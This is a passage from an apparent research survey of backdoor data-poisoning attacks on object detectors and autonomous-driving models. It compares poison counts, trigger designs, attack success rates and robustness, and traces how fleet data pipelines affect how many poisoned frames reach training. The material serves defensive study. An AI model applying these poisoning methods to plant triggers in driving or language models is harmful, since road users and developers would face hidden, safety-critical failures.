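Twenty images are very few for a vanishing attack, given how badly such attacks did in the BadDet+ tests. But the T-shirt is a large object, and the detector had to ignore only people wearing it, while Dunnett and colleagues used small patches and tried to hide objects of every class. They did not include the T-shirt attack in their comparison, so it's unclear how it would have done under their scoring. The twenty-image result is still a reason not to treat a thousand images as a safe minimum for detectors.

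At the other extreme, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, poisoned 30% of COCO (about 35,000 images) to change objects' classes and 70% (about 83,000) to make objects vanish. They chose these rates for a strong attack, not as the smallest that would work. Like Dunnett and colleagues, they assume an attacker who controls the training and hands the finished model to the victim, so their numbers can't serve as minimum counts for attacks that only poison the data.

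Their more useful finding for driving is that a backdoor trained with the trigger in one position worked much less often when the trigger appeared elsewhere. They trained DETR, a transformer-based detector, with a patch always in the top-left corner of the image, then tested it with the patch in the corner and at points across the whole image. Averaged over six attack goals, ASR was 94.4% in the corner and 20.5% across the image. When they trained with photographs of a real mug, digitally inserted at varied positions, sizes and viewing angles, the averages were 94.2% in the corner and 91.4% across the image.

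This is another reason not to rely on fixed-corner results to predict how attacks would work on the road. The scores also depend on how researchers count successes. When an attack aims to change objects' classes, Liu and colleagues count an image as a success if at least one object gets the attacker's class, while Chan and colleagues count each object separately. If the attack changed one of ten objects in an image, it would score 100% by the first method and 10% by the second.

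| Study | Poisoned images | Poison share | Access the attacker needs | Test in real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 20 | 0.14% | Training data | Yes, over 90% ASR |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,779; levels off near 1,065 | 1.5%; levels off near 0.9% | Labels | Nine videos, averages of 95% or more |
| Luo and colleagues | About 5,900, if counted by image | 5% | Training data | A few examples, no ASR |
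| Chan and colleagues | About 500 to 35,000 | 10% to 30% | Training data | None |
| Liu and colleagues | About 35,000 to 83,000 | 30% to 70% | Training process | Real mug, inserted digitally |

The counts differ by a factor of more than four thousand, but they cannot be used to determine how the requirement changes with dataset size, because every row but the first includes COCO and no study tested the same attack at the same count on datasets of different sizes.

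### Clean fine-tuning removes some detector backdoors

Developers often take a detector trained on one large dataset and fine-tune it on their own. Chan and colleagues tested whether this removes a backdoor by training on poisoned COCO and then on clean VOC data. The results depended strongly on the goal:

| Attack goal | Faster R-CNN, before / after | YOLOv3, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| False object | 95.4% / 93.8% | 95.8% / 92.1% |
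| Vanished object | 80.0% / 63.0% | 57.4% / 50.9% |
| Changed class, object beside the trigger | 62.8% / 18.1% | 59.4% / 17.6% |
| Changed class, every object | 47.4% / 13.9% | 48.5% / 14.5% |

The "before" figures come from COCO test images and the "after" figures from VOC, so small differences mean little, but the large falls for changed classes are probably real. Chan and colleagues suggest that these backdoors depend on both the trigger and what the model has learned about each object, which fine-tuning changes. Cars look much the same in both datasets, and the model still misclassified 38% of them as people after fine-tuning. The "tv" class covers a wider range of things in VOC than in COCO, and the model misclassified only 5% of those objects as people.

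A false object depends only on the trigger, which the clean VOC images don't contain. The survival of these backdoors therefore fits the earlier gradient calculation for the yellow square.

Small amounts of clean data also failed to reliably remove backdoors in other tests. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their Faster R-CNN on a tenth of the clean test images, and its mAP on triggered images stayed below 15. Dunnett and colleagues used 50 or 100 clean traffic-sign images, with ten random selections of each size, and the BadDet+ backdoors that make objects vanish mostly kept an ASR above 40%.

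A more targeted repair looks promising. In their later study, Dunnett and colleagues start with a backdoored detector and a small clean dataset, without knowing the trigger or whether the attack was meant to change classes or hide objects. They imitate a backdoor by making small changes to one object's pixels until the detector mislabels or misses it. Then they train the detector to find the object correctly despite those changes, focusing the correction on the candidates that cover it. On FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO, this reduced ASR more than repair methods borrowed from classifiers did, and the detectors recovered more of the true objects.

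The method doesn't deal with backdoors that make a detector report false objects, which Dunnett and colleagues leave out of their threat model. In the BadDet study, these backdoors were the easiest to plant and best survived clean fine-tuning.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published detector study appears to have held the poison count fixed while increasing the amount of clean data, as Carlini and Terzis did for image-text models. A fairly simple grid of training runs would fill this gap, testing three dataset sizes and five poison counts with one detector, one trigger and one goal at a time.

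Suppose that 100 poisoned images are just enough in a dataset of 10,000. The two rules then predict different outcomes in the larger datasets:

| Poisoned images | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total | 1 million in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Fails under both | Fails under both | Fails under both |
| 100 | Works under both | Works only under fixed count | Works only under fixed count |
| 300 | Works under both | Works only under fixed count | Works only under fixed count |
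| 1,000 | Works under both | Works under both | Works only under fixed count |
| 3,000 | Works under both | Works under both | Works only under fixed count |

The experiment needs runs with few poisoned images. If every run used 3,000 poisoned images and no dataset exceeded 100,000 images, every attack would succeed, and the researchers would learn as little as they do from the false-object results on VOC and COCO. The largest dataset size would need a larger image collection than COCO.

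With three random seeds per cell, each attack goal requires 45 runs. The three goals (false objects, changed classes and vanished objects) require 135 in total, plus nine clean runs for comparison. The counts in the table are about a factor of three apart, which would determine g to within about 0.24 over a hundredfold increase in data. That is enough to distinguish g = 0 from g = 1, but not from g = 0.2. Extra runs near the threshold, at counts a factor of 1.5 apart, would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.09.

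For a valid comparison, the main grid should put one poisoned object in each poisoned image, so that the numbers of poisoned images and poisoned boxes are equal. The trigger's position and size should vary in both training and testing. A few extra runs could pack the same number of poisoned boxes into a tenth as many images to show which count matters more.

The main grid should train every run for the same number of passes over its dataset. Each poisoned image then gets the same number of exposures whatever the dataset's size, which better isolates the effect of added clean data, although larger datasets take many more training steps. One row should repeat the test with a constant number of steps, in which case the exposures per poisoned image fall as the dataset grows.

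The clean images should contain no triggers at first. Researchers could then repeat a row with a known rate of contradicting frames to test whether the number of poisoned frames needed starts to grow with the dataset once contradicting frames outnumber poisoned ones. For every run, they should report clean mAP, ASR per object and the proportion of triggered objects that the detector still assigns to their true class. For vanishing attacks, they should also test the clean detector on triggered objects to measure how many it misses without a backdoor.

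## Driving video: what counts as one poisoned sample

Car cameras record continuously, so a driving dataset can be divided into samples in several ways. A lane detector trains on single labelled frames, a model that answers questions about the road trains on questions and answers, and a model that predicts traffic trains on short video clips. Researchers have planted backdoors in all three kinds of model, and a "poisoned sample" means something different for each. To compare the numbers of poisoned samples, we need to know how many separate scenes they came from.

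### One labelled frame per clip

Some of the smallest counts of poisoned frames for a driving model come from lane detection. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 labelled training frames (0.55% to 2.8%) in TuSimple, a public collection of 20-frame road clips in which only the last frame of each clip has labels. They added the trigger, two traffic cones in an unusual arrangement, to each poisoned frame and changed the lane labels to point the wrong way.

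A lane detector outputs lines rather than classes, so attack success rate (ASR) is an awkward measure. Han and colleagues measured the angle between the direction the car should take and the direction it would take if it followed the detected lanes. The table gives the average angle over 50 test images containing the cones, for four lane detectors of different designs.

| Lane detector | No poison | 20 poisoned images | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
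|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 22.5° | 22.9° | 23.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.9° | 26.1° | 26.3° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 17.2° | 19.6° | 19.0° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 23.8° | 23.6° | 24.4° | 24.6° |

UltraFast was the least affected, averaging 18.5° across the five poisoned runs, compared with 23.1° to 25.7° for the others. On clean images, every backdoored model's average error stayed below 3°.

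Increasing the number of poisoned images from 20 to 100 raised the average angle by only 5° for UltraFast and by 0.8° to 2.3° for the other three. The minimum is therefore probably below 20 images, but nobody tested fewer than 20 here. The average angle also doesn't show how often the attack works, because an average of 23° could mean that every image was off by 23° or that half were off by 46°. Han and colleagues report an overall success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the data poisoned.

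In another version of the attack, the labels look right. The poisoned images seem normal at full size but turn into different pictures containing the cones when the training software shrinks them. With 100 left-turn and 100 right-turn images, this version gave average angles of 21° to 35°. A developer could spot the mismatch by checking the images after resizing.

In physical tests, the researchers put real cones in front of two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo test car and a small unmanned vehicle. In one run, the small vehicle read a right turn as a left turn and drove into the trees beside the road. These tests were demonstrations, and the researchers gave no success rates for them.

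TuSimple has one labelled frame per clip, so the 20 poisoned images came from 20 different clips. In a dataset with every frame labelled, 20 images could be less than a second of video. The poisoned share also depends on whether unlabelled frames are counted. The 20 images are 0.55% of the 3,626 labelled frames but only 0.03% of the 72,520 recorded frames.

### Several questions about one picture

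In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked DriveVLM, a vision-language model that answers questions about driving scenes. They trained it on DriveLM-nuScenes, which pairs images from a car's six cameras with questions and answers. The trigger combined graffiti that an image generator painted onto walls in the scene with a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. When both were present, the model was meant to include the attacker's text in its answer.

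The table gives the ASR for the full trigger and for each part alone, on the smaller ("Base") and larger ("Large") versions of the model.

| Trigger | Model | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and translated question | Base | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Graffiti and translated question | Large | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Translated question only | Base | 60% | 95% | 100% |
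| Translated question only | Large | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Graffiti only | Base | 10% | 15% | 65% |
| Graffiti only | Large | 5% | 10% | 20% |

Most of the attack's effect came from the translated question. An attacker who can paint a wall but can't choose the language of the questions is limited to the last two rows, where even 10% poisoning gave an ASR of only 65% and 20%. The graffiti was less effective on the larger model, whereas a visual backdoor was easier to plant in larger CLIP models. This may be because both versions of DriveVLM use the same image network and differ only in the size of the language part.

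These rates are imprecise. All are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 triggered test cases. With 20 cases, a measured rate of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 90%. The tests used digitally edited images rather than real graffiti.

Wang and colleagues report the poison as a share of the data but don't state the total number of question-answer pairs, so the shares can't be converted into counts. Even the number of poisoned pairs would not be enough to judge the attack, because several questions can refer to the same images, and ten pairs could show anywhere from one street to ten.

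Ordinary test scores did not reveal the poisoning. With 10% of the data poisoned, the smaller model's BLEU-1 score, which measures word overlap with reference answers, rose from 62.0 to 65.5, while two other text scores fell slightly.

### Overlapping windows of video

Some driving systems use a world model, which predicts the next few frames of video from the last few. A second network then plans the car's path from that prediction. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked the world model of one such system in *BadDreamer*. Each training sample was a window of eight frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and the model predicted the last four frames from the first four.

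Each poisoned window has an oncoming delivery rider in yellow edited into its first four frames, while the last four are left as recorded. The rider vanishes halfway through, so the model learns to predict an empty road. An attacker on the street could not stage this with a real rider, so the attack needs access to the recorded video.

With a stated poison share of 2.5%, the rider was missing from the predicted frames in 86.2% of tests, and in 70.0% the planned path also continued as if the road were clear. With 5%, these rates were 92.5% and 86.2%. A model without the backdoor also made these errors, at rates of 18.8% and 12.5%, so not every failure is due to the poison. The tests used edited recordings, and the planner did not drive a car, even in a simulator. Shuai and colleagues list only 14 and 28 triggered validation windows for the two poison levels, so the rates may be based on few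 scenes.

In an appendix, they count the same poison in three ways:

| Stated share | Edited frames | Poisoned windows available | Poisoned windows used per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 744 | 1,268 | 853 |
| 5% | 1,500 | 2,613 | 1,707 |

There are more poisoned windows than edited frames because the windows overlap. A run of four edited frames falls at least partly within the first half of seven windows. If the 744 frames form 186 runs of four, they would produce 1,302 windows, close to the 1,268 reported. The same calculation for the 1,500 frames gives 2,625 windows, close to the 2,613 reported. So the smaller poison set probably contains about 186 separate edited moments.

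Training runs for 20 passes with 853 windows per pass, which gives 17,060 exposures. So the same poison can be described as 186 moments, 744 frames, 1,268 windows or 17,060 exposures, and the largest number is about 90 times the smallest.

Even the 2.5% poisoning rate depends on the total used. The 853 poisoned samples are 3.0% of the 28,130 windows in the training set, but 2.5% of about 34,100, which matches the size of the training and validation sets combined.

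### Whole drives as samples

The largest unit in these studies is a trajectory, the record of one complete drive. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) poisoned whole trajectories to attack agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, which learn from a fixed record of past actions and rewards. The trigger was the movement of two other cars, for example passing the agent on both sides at once. In the poisoned trajectories, the attacker also changed the recorded actions and rewards so that the agent learned to swerve left or brake suddenly.

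All tests took place in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where the agent received distances and speeds rather than camera images. The researchers poisoned 10% of the trajectories and measured the mission violation rate, the share of drives in which the agent fails to reach its destination. With the learning algorithm they used for their main results, the agent failed all 100 test drives at each of three difficulty levels when the two cars passed together. With a more complicated trigger, in which one car braked and the other overtook, it failed 90%, 73% and 56% of drives at the three levels.

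A drive can fail for reasons other than the attack. At the hardest level, the agent that failed 56% of drives with the complicated trigger also failed 21% without any trigger. The failure rate can also miss an attack's effect. At the same level, an agent trained by simple imitation failed 31% of drives with a trigger and 35% without one, but the trigger made it stray much further from a clean agent's path. At the two easier levels, the trigger raised that agent's failure rate from 33% to 90% and from 45% to 71%.

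The 10% figure overstates the poisoned share of driving time because, as Chen and colleagues note, poisoned trajectories are usually much shorter than normal ones. But it understates how much data the attacker supplied. The attacker also added an equal number of near-miss trajectories, in which the other cars did something similar to the trigger and the agent drove correctly, which roughly doubled the attacker's data. Agents trained without these extra trajectories failed 78% to 100% of drives that contained only a near miss, compared with at most 13% for agents trained with them.

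To check that the triggers were rare, the researchers searched recordings of real US traffic and found that simultaneous passing made up 0.13% of all passing events. That is rare enough to go unnoticed in a small dataset, but a fleet dataset with a million passing events would contain about 1,300 examples of drivers reacting normally to the trigger, which would contradict the poisoned samples.

The table compares the four attacks on driving models.

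| Study | One sample | Poisoned samples | Share | Result with trigger | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Labelled frame from its own clip | 20 to 100 | 0.55% to 2.8% | Lanes rotated 16° to 26° on average; about 96% ASR overall | Edited images; physical demonstrations |
| Wang and colleagues | Question-answer pair | Not stated | 2.5% to 10% | 75% to 100% ASR; 5% to 65% with graffiti alone | Edited images |
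| Shuai and colleagues | Eight-frame window | 853 or 1,707 per pass | 2.5% or 5% | 86% or 93% ASR for the missing rider | Edited video |
| Chen and colleagues | Whole drive | Reported as a share | 10% | 56% to 100% of drives failed | Simulator |

None of these experiments kept the poison fixed while adding clean data, so they can't distinguish a fixed count from a fixed share.

### Ten seconds of one street

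Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h films an object from 60 metres away until it passes. That takes just over four seconds and produces about 130 frames at 30 frames a second. Two such passes would yield more than 250 frames. In the pretraining test by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but those documents were separate samples. The frames would show one street twice, perhaps with the same parked cars and the same light.

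Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike. They estimate how many independent answers the group is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Here n is the number of frames and c is the correlation between any two of them. If c is 0, the frames are unrelated and each counts in full. If c is 1, they are identical and together count as one. The formula comes from the variance of an average. An average of n correlated observations is as precise as an average of n_eff independent ones.

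With c = 0.9, one clip of 300 frames is worth

300 / (1 + 299 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 independent frames

A longer clip would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/c. If the 300 frames came from 100 unrelated clips of three frames each, every clip would be worth 3/2.8, or 1.07, and the total would be about 107. The advantage of spreading frames across clips remains large for other values of c:

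| Correlation (c) | One clip of 300 frames | 100 clips of three frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 107 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 101 |

The formula is only an illustration here, because it describes the precision of averages, not how a network learns a backdoor, and the values of c are assumptions. Real correlations also vary within a clip, since frames half a second apart look more alike than frames five seconds apart.

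Near-identical frames can still help an attacker. In the simplified calculation for the yellow square, each poisoned frame increases the weight on the trigger, whether or not it resembles the others. Three hundred near-copies would act much like one frame shown 300 times. But repetition also increases the weight on everything else in the picture. If all the poisoned frames show the same junction, a shopfront in the background predicts the attacker's label as well as the trigger does. The model may learn to rely on the shopfront and ignore the trigger on any other street.

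Clean frames of the same junction could solve this problem for the attacker. They show the shopfront with correct labels and no trigger, so the model learns that the shopfront doesn't matter. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean data helped in a similar way, as ordinary number lists taught a model to link a trait to a name. Fleet cars pass busy junctions many times a day, so such frames probably exist for many places.

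This reasoning still needs a direct test. Researchers could keep the total at 300 poisoned frames and take them from one clip, ten clips or a hundred, then measure the attack success rate in places that were not in the training data.

### Distance, angle and size

A trigger on the road changes appearance as the car moves. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters for a backdoor that makes a detector fail across the whole image. The researchers trained YOLOv5 and filmed physical triggers from five angles and at five distances between 1 and 5 metres. In one version, the training images all contained the same picture of a basketball. In the other, they trained on many variations of the ball made by an image generator and tested with a real basketball.

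| Camera position | Same picture in training | Varied training, real ball |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of 15° | 15.0% | 58.5% |
| Middle angle | 95.0% | 91.5% |
| Angle of 165° | 14.3% | 60.0% |
| Nearest distance (1 m) | 53.9% | 53.7% |
| Second distance | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| Third distance | 39.6% | 98.0% |
| Fourth distance | 4.6% | 86.7% |
| Farthest distance (5 m) | 0% | 40.5% |

The two versions worked about equally well from the middle angle, but the trigger with varied training was much more reliable from the sides and from farther away. The object's shape may explain part of this difference, because a ball looks round from every side, while a flat picture looks narrower at an angle.

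Zhang and colleagues calculated each rate from 100 consecutive frames, or about three seconds of video at 30 frames a second. By the reasoning above, each row is closer to one observation than to a hundred. The distances are very short for driving. A car at 50 km/h covers five metres in about a third of a second, and even the better trigger worked less than half the time at five metres. A larger object would presumably work from farther away, since it would fill as much of the image as a smaller object does up close. As in many detector studies, the attacker controlled the training process and poisoned 10% of the data.

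The size of the trigger relative to the object it is placed on can matter more than the amount of poison. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) tried to stop YOLOv5 from detecting people by scaling the trigger to each person's size in the image. With 10% of the labelled boxes poisoned, the attack success rate was 85.9%, compared with 20.4% for the fixed-size trigger from BadDet.

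The scaled trigger still reached 57.5% with 1% of the boxes poisoned. On COCO, the dataset used in the test, about 8,500 boxes with scaled triggers did better than 85,000 with fixed ones. The test may favour the scaled trigger if the researchers also scaled the triggers in the test images.

Not every kind of variety helped. When Qian and colleagues varied the poisoned images by distance, rotation, brightness or noise, using methods from image classification, the attack succeeded only 17% to 24% of the time. Poisoned samples apparently have to vary in the same way as the scenes where the attacker will use the trigger.

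In more recent physical tests of BadDet+ on traffic signs, several vanishing attacks also worked less well with real triggers than with digital ones.

### Blur, light and similar objects

Qian and colleagues also simulated poor viewing conditions. Mild motion blur made little difference, but heavy blur stopped most attacks. The ASR was 78.6% at the lowest blur setting, 76.3% at a moderate one and 10.4% at the highest. Training on deliberately disturbed triggers raised these figures to 82.7%, 81.5% and 15.4%. Simulated rain reduced the ASR only slightly, from 74.1% with the fewest drops to 69.4% with the most. Changes in colour saturation, used to simulate changes in light, had a much larger effect than rain. At a fifth of normal saturation, the ASR without the extra training was 25.4%.

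Blur interfered less with backdoors in face recognition. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* reports that the backdoors mostly kept working on blurred, compressed or noisy photographs, especially when the triggers were large objects such as sunglasses and bandanas. With some smaller triggers, ASR fell along with the model's ordinary accuracy. A face fills most of the photograph in that study, whereas a trigger beside a road may cover only a small part of the frame. Blur may therefore weaken some triggers on the road, but developers can't rely on it as a defense.

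The object's location also mattered. In one of the face-recognition models, moving the bandana off the face cut ASR from 98% to 72%, and moving the sunglasses off the face cut it from 99% to 81%. The model had learned to rely mainly on the face. A driving model may likewise give less weight to an object on the pavement than to one on the sign or vehicle being recognised, in which case the roadside object would need more poisoned samples.

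The training images also determine how closely an object must resemble the trigger to activate the backdoor. In the same study, more than half of 26 other accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated the sunglasses backdoor, because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean photographs. When the researchers removed those three people from the training data, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

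Fleet data contains many everyday objects that resemble a possible trigger, so a backdoor learned from it would probably be selective. That makes accidental activation less likely, so routine testing is less likely to reveal the backdoor. The attacker's poison also has to show the model which details distinguish the trigger from similar objects.

A car driving past a real object records it at many distances and from several angles, but usually in one kind of weather and light and against one background. A second car a minute later adds little variety compared with a pass at night, in rain or on another street. An attacker who relies on a roadside object would therefore need passes in a range of conditions, and the number of frames is weak evidence of whether the poisoned data includes them.

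### Counting clips, with frames and places alongside

The best single unit for counting poison in driving data is the clip, provided that a clip means one vehicle's pass by the trigger. Counting frames can easily inflate the number, because a car stuck in traffic beside the trigger for one minute would record 1,800 frames that add little more than a single frame would. Counting labelled objects inflates it further when a frame contains several. Counting only places undercounts, because the same junction looks quite different at noon and on a wet night.

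A useful report should count frames and places as well as clips, because the number of frames per clip determines how many exposures the model gets and the number of places shows how varied the backgrounds are. It might read "240 poisoned frames from 80 clips at 12 places, with 310 altered labels". It should also give the number of passes over the data. The 80 clips are probably a better match than the 240 frames for the 250 documents in the language-model experiments, since each document was a separate piece of text.

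The poisoned share needs the same unit in the numerator and the denominator. A billion frames, divided into ten-second clips at 30 frames a second, make about 3.3 million clips. If a backdoor needed 250 poisoned clips, that would be one clip in about 13,000. Counting those clips as 250 frames would give one in four million and understate the share by a factor of 300. Even one in 13,000 is well below the 0.1% share that earlier work on language models assumed. But developers rarely train on every frame of a clip, so the number of poisoned frames used in training depends on how many they keep.

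## From billions of recorded frames to the frames a model trains on

Developers record far more driving than they train on, and a poisoned frame has no effect unless it is used in training. Published figures often make this difference unclear, because some give the distance cars have driven, some the video they have sent back, and some the data a model was trained on.

### Miles driven, video uploaded and data trained on

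The largest figures are for miles driven. By spring 2026, Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software and were adding about 29 million miles a day, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). In November, Sina Auto (2026) republished a company figure of more than 27.5 billion kilometres, or about 17 billion miles, for Tesla's driver assistance. Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously by December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

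At 30 miles an hour, a car takes two minutes to drive a mile, and in that time a camera recording 30 frames a second captures 3,600 frames. Ten billion miles would produce about 36 trillion frames per camera, and 200 million miles about 720 billion.

Most of this video never leaves the car. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, spoke of 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could ever store. He didn't specify a period, but *Tesla Unveils Advanced AI and Simulation Tools*, a blog post by the vendor EVBase, puts the figure at 500 years every day. That is about 4.4 million hours a day, or one hour from each of 4.4 million cars, which is plausible for Tesla's fleet.

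Under Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, owners must consent before their cars share camera recordings for fleet learning. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* describes these recordings as clips of several megabytes, "collected only in limited scenarios". According to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, two kinds of recording can leave a robotaxi: fleet-learning clips, and clips of up to 30 seconds from serious safety events such as collisions.

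Elluswamy didn't say how much video Tesla trains on, but NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, has published figures for its driving models. Alpamayo 1.5 learned from 80,000 hours of multi-camera driving, according to *Alpamayo 1.5 10B*. Its successor learned from roughly 115,000 hours, according to *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026).

Public driving datasets have become much larger. Wang and colleagues used nuScenes, which has 1,000 driving scenes, 700 of them for training. NVIDIA has released 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries. *CROWD* (2026), which compares public datasets, lists this release as 306,152 clips of 20 seconds from seven cameras. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) used footage from the company NATIX, cut into 6.3 million short training clips.

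The table gives these sizes in images, calculated as seconds of driving times frames per second times the number of cameras. The nuScenes figure includes only the labelled moments.

| Data | Published size | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, training part | 28,130 labelled moments, six cameras | 169,000 |
| NATIX footage, training part | 6.3 million clips of 2.5 seconds, front camera | 140 million at 9 frames a second |
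| NVIDIA's public dataset | 1,727 hours, seven cameras | 1.3 billion at an assumed 30 frames a second |
| Alpamayo 2 Super's training data | 115,000 hours | 25 billion, assuming six cameras at 10 frames a second |
| Tesla's fleet, one day of driving | 500 years | 3.8 trillion, assuming eight cameras at 30 frames a second |

NVIDIA gives the image count for both Alpamayo models as "more than 1 billion", which is evidently a minimum. Alpamayo 1.5 takes frames 0.1 seconds apart from four cameras, according to *ReactBench-AD* (2026). At that rate, its 80,000 hours of driving would contain about 11.5 billion images. One billion would be only 3.5 images per second across all cameras.

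A training set of a billion frames is therefore realistic, and the largest may be ten times that size or more. The 115,000 hours divide into about 20.7 million 20-second clips, so 250 poisoned clips would be one in 83,000.

### Recording rules and upload

Developers can't store everything a fleet films, so they must choose what to collect. Elluswamy described three methods: using explicit triggers (recording rules, unrelated to backdoor triggers), using small neural networks to detect particular scenarios, and comparing the model's predictions with what happened next.

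These rules lower the number of poisoned frames collected, because most of them stay in the car along with most ordinary frames. But the rules can raise the proportion of collected frames that are poisoned if they respond to something in the poisoned scenes, because the fleet will then send those scenes back far more often than uneventful motorway driving.

The comparison method could also counteract a backdoor. Suppose a backdoored model predicts a swerve whenever the trigger is in view, while human drivers keep going straight. Each disagreement could flag the scene for collection, so the fleet would gather clips of the correct behaviour that contradict the poisoned frames, even if nobody knew about the backdoor. This would work only if cars ran the model in the background while people drove, and if they passed the trigger often enough. No published experiment seems to have tested it.

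Tesla used a similar search to correct an ordinary error. Inside Autonomous Vehicles reported that the company's cars were braking for vehicles parked at the roadside, so Tesla searched the fleet for more examples and added 14,000 videos to its training set. Elluswamy said that the retrained networks recognised such vehicles as parked and that the cars no longer needed to brake for them.

Upload rules also affect how easily a developer can trace a bad frame. Under Tesla's privacy notice, recordings remain anonymous unless they come from a safety event. This protects owners but makes it harder to tell whether 80 suspicious clips came from 80 cars or from one.

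### Thinning the video

Developers usually keep only some of the frames in each clip. OpenScene, a version of the 1,200-hour public dataset nuPlan, keeps two frames a second. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) divided 662,866 OpenScene frames into 32,539 ten-second clips, because treating single frames as independent samples would be unrealistic.

Sampling two frames a second instead of 30 cuts the number of poisoned frames by a factor of 15. Clean frames fall by the same factor, so the poisoned share stays the same. The number of poisoned clips also stays the same. If a car recorded 130 frames of a roadside object during a four-second pass, about nine would remain. The other 121 added little variety, so removing them probably weakens a backdoor much less than cutting the number of poisoned clips by a factor of 15 would.

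Software that compares images and deletes near-duplicates has a less predictable effect. It removes much of the repetitive footage, such as a car waiting at a red light, and less of anything that looks unusual. If the poisoned frames resemble one another, their number falls, but their share of the dataset still rises if the software deletes a larger proportion of the clean frames.

Developers also hold some data back for validation and testing. The NATIX study split its footage by whole trips, with 85% for training, 5% for validation and 10% for testing. A split like this removes about 15% of the poisoned frames from training, but it doesn't expose the backdoor. Poisoned frames in the test set also carry the attacker's label, so the test would count the backdoored answer as correct.

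### Searching for rare scenes

Much of a fleet's footage is uneventful, and typically only 10% of it goes into training, according to Washabaugh in *NVIDIA Unveils Open Physical AI Dataset to Advance Robotics*. That figure comes from a passage about academic researchers and small companies. A fleet the size of Tesla's must use a far smaller fraction.

The selection is rarely random. For *CASCADE*, NVIDIA's dataset of complex driving scenes, people picked more than 2,000 eventful clips from a collection of about 300,000. A classifier trained on these examples then chose about 30,000 candidates from the whole collection, and annotators labelled 2,066 of them, or about one in 145 of all the clips.

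These are averages. A clip of an empty motorway presumably had almost no chance of selection, while one that closely resembled the hand-picked examples may have been nearly certain to pass the classifier. Rare-scene search can therefore increase the poison share more than any other step, but only if the software classifies the poisoned frames as eventful. It will select few or none of the frames it classifies as ordinary.

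Developers may also balance the kinds of scene they select. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes an earlier model in NVIDIA's series, rule-based software sorts clips into 16 scenarios, such as lane changes and speed bumps, and evens out the number of clips in each. Sixteen equal groups would each make up 6.25% of the selected data. If one group accounted for 0.1% of the recordings, its clips, including any poisoned ones, would be about 60 times as likely to enter the training set as the average clip.

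### Labelling

*Alpamayo-R1* also describes how NVIDIA labels clips with short explanations of the car's decisions. People write or verify the labels for only about 10% of these samples, and large vision-language models such as GPT-5 label the rest. A second annotator checks each human-labelled sample, and experienced auditors then review 10% to 20% of those samples. Annotators also throw out samples that show illegal or unsafe driving.

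Correcting a poisoned frame's label removes the poison and turns the frame into a contradicting frame, one that shows the trigger with the right label. If checks correct 150 of 250 false labels, 100 poisoned frames remain. Assuming no other frames contain the trigger, the share of trigger frames with the attacker's label falls from 100% to 40%.

Some labels get no such check. A model that learns to drive by imitation also trains on the path the car took, which software calculates from the car's motion. Correcting the written explanation doesn't change that path, although the filter for unsafe driving may remove the whole sample.

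### Repeated passes and later training stages

The NATIX study drew between 10 million and 28 million samples from its 6.3 million clips, or 1.6 to 4.5 per clip on average. Wang and colleagues made 15 passes over their much smaller driving dataset. 250 poisoned samples would produce about 400 to 1,100 exposures in total at the NATIX rates, and 3,750 over 15 passes. Small experiments may therefore give each poisoned sample several times as many exposures as large-scale training would.

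Driving models also train in stages, with different data in each. Alpamayo-R1 first learns to output driving paths, then learns to explain its decisions, and finally improves through reinforcement learning, using scores for its answers. For Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA lists about 3.7 million written explanations. If each still covers eight seconds of video, as in *Alpamayo-R1*, they cover at most 8,200 hours, or 7% of the 115,000 hours. Most poisoned frames from the first stage would not appear in the second, but any that did would get extra exposures.

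Some training frames come from outside the developer's own fleet. NVIDIA, for example, mixed public driving data into Alpamayo 1.5's training set, and such frames bypass the fleet's recording rules. A developer therefore needs a separate estimate for each source and each stage, and can then add them up.

### Calculating the exposures

For one source and one stage of training, the estimate is

expected exposures = recorded poisoned frames × chance of selection × average uses per selected frame

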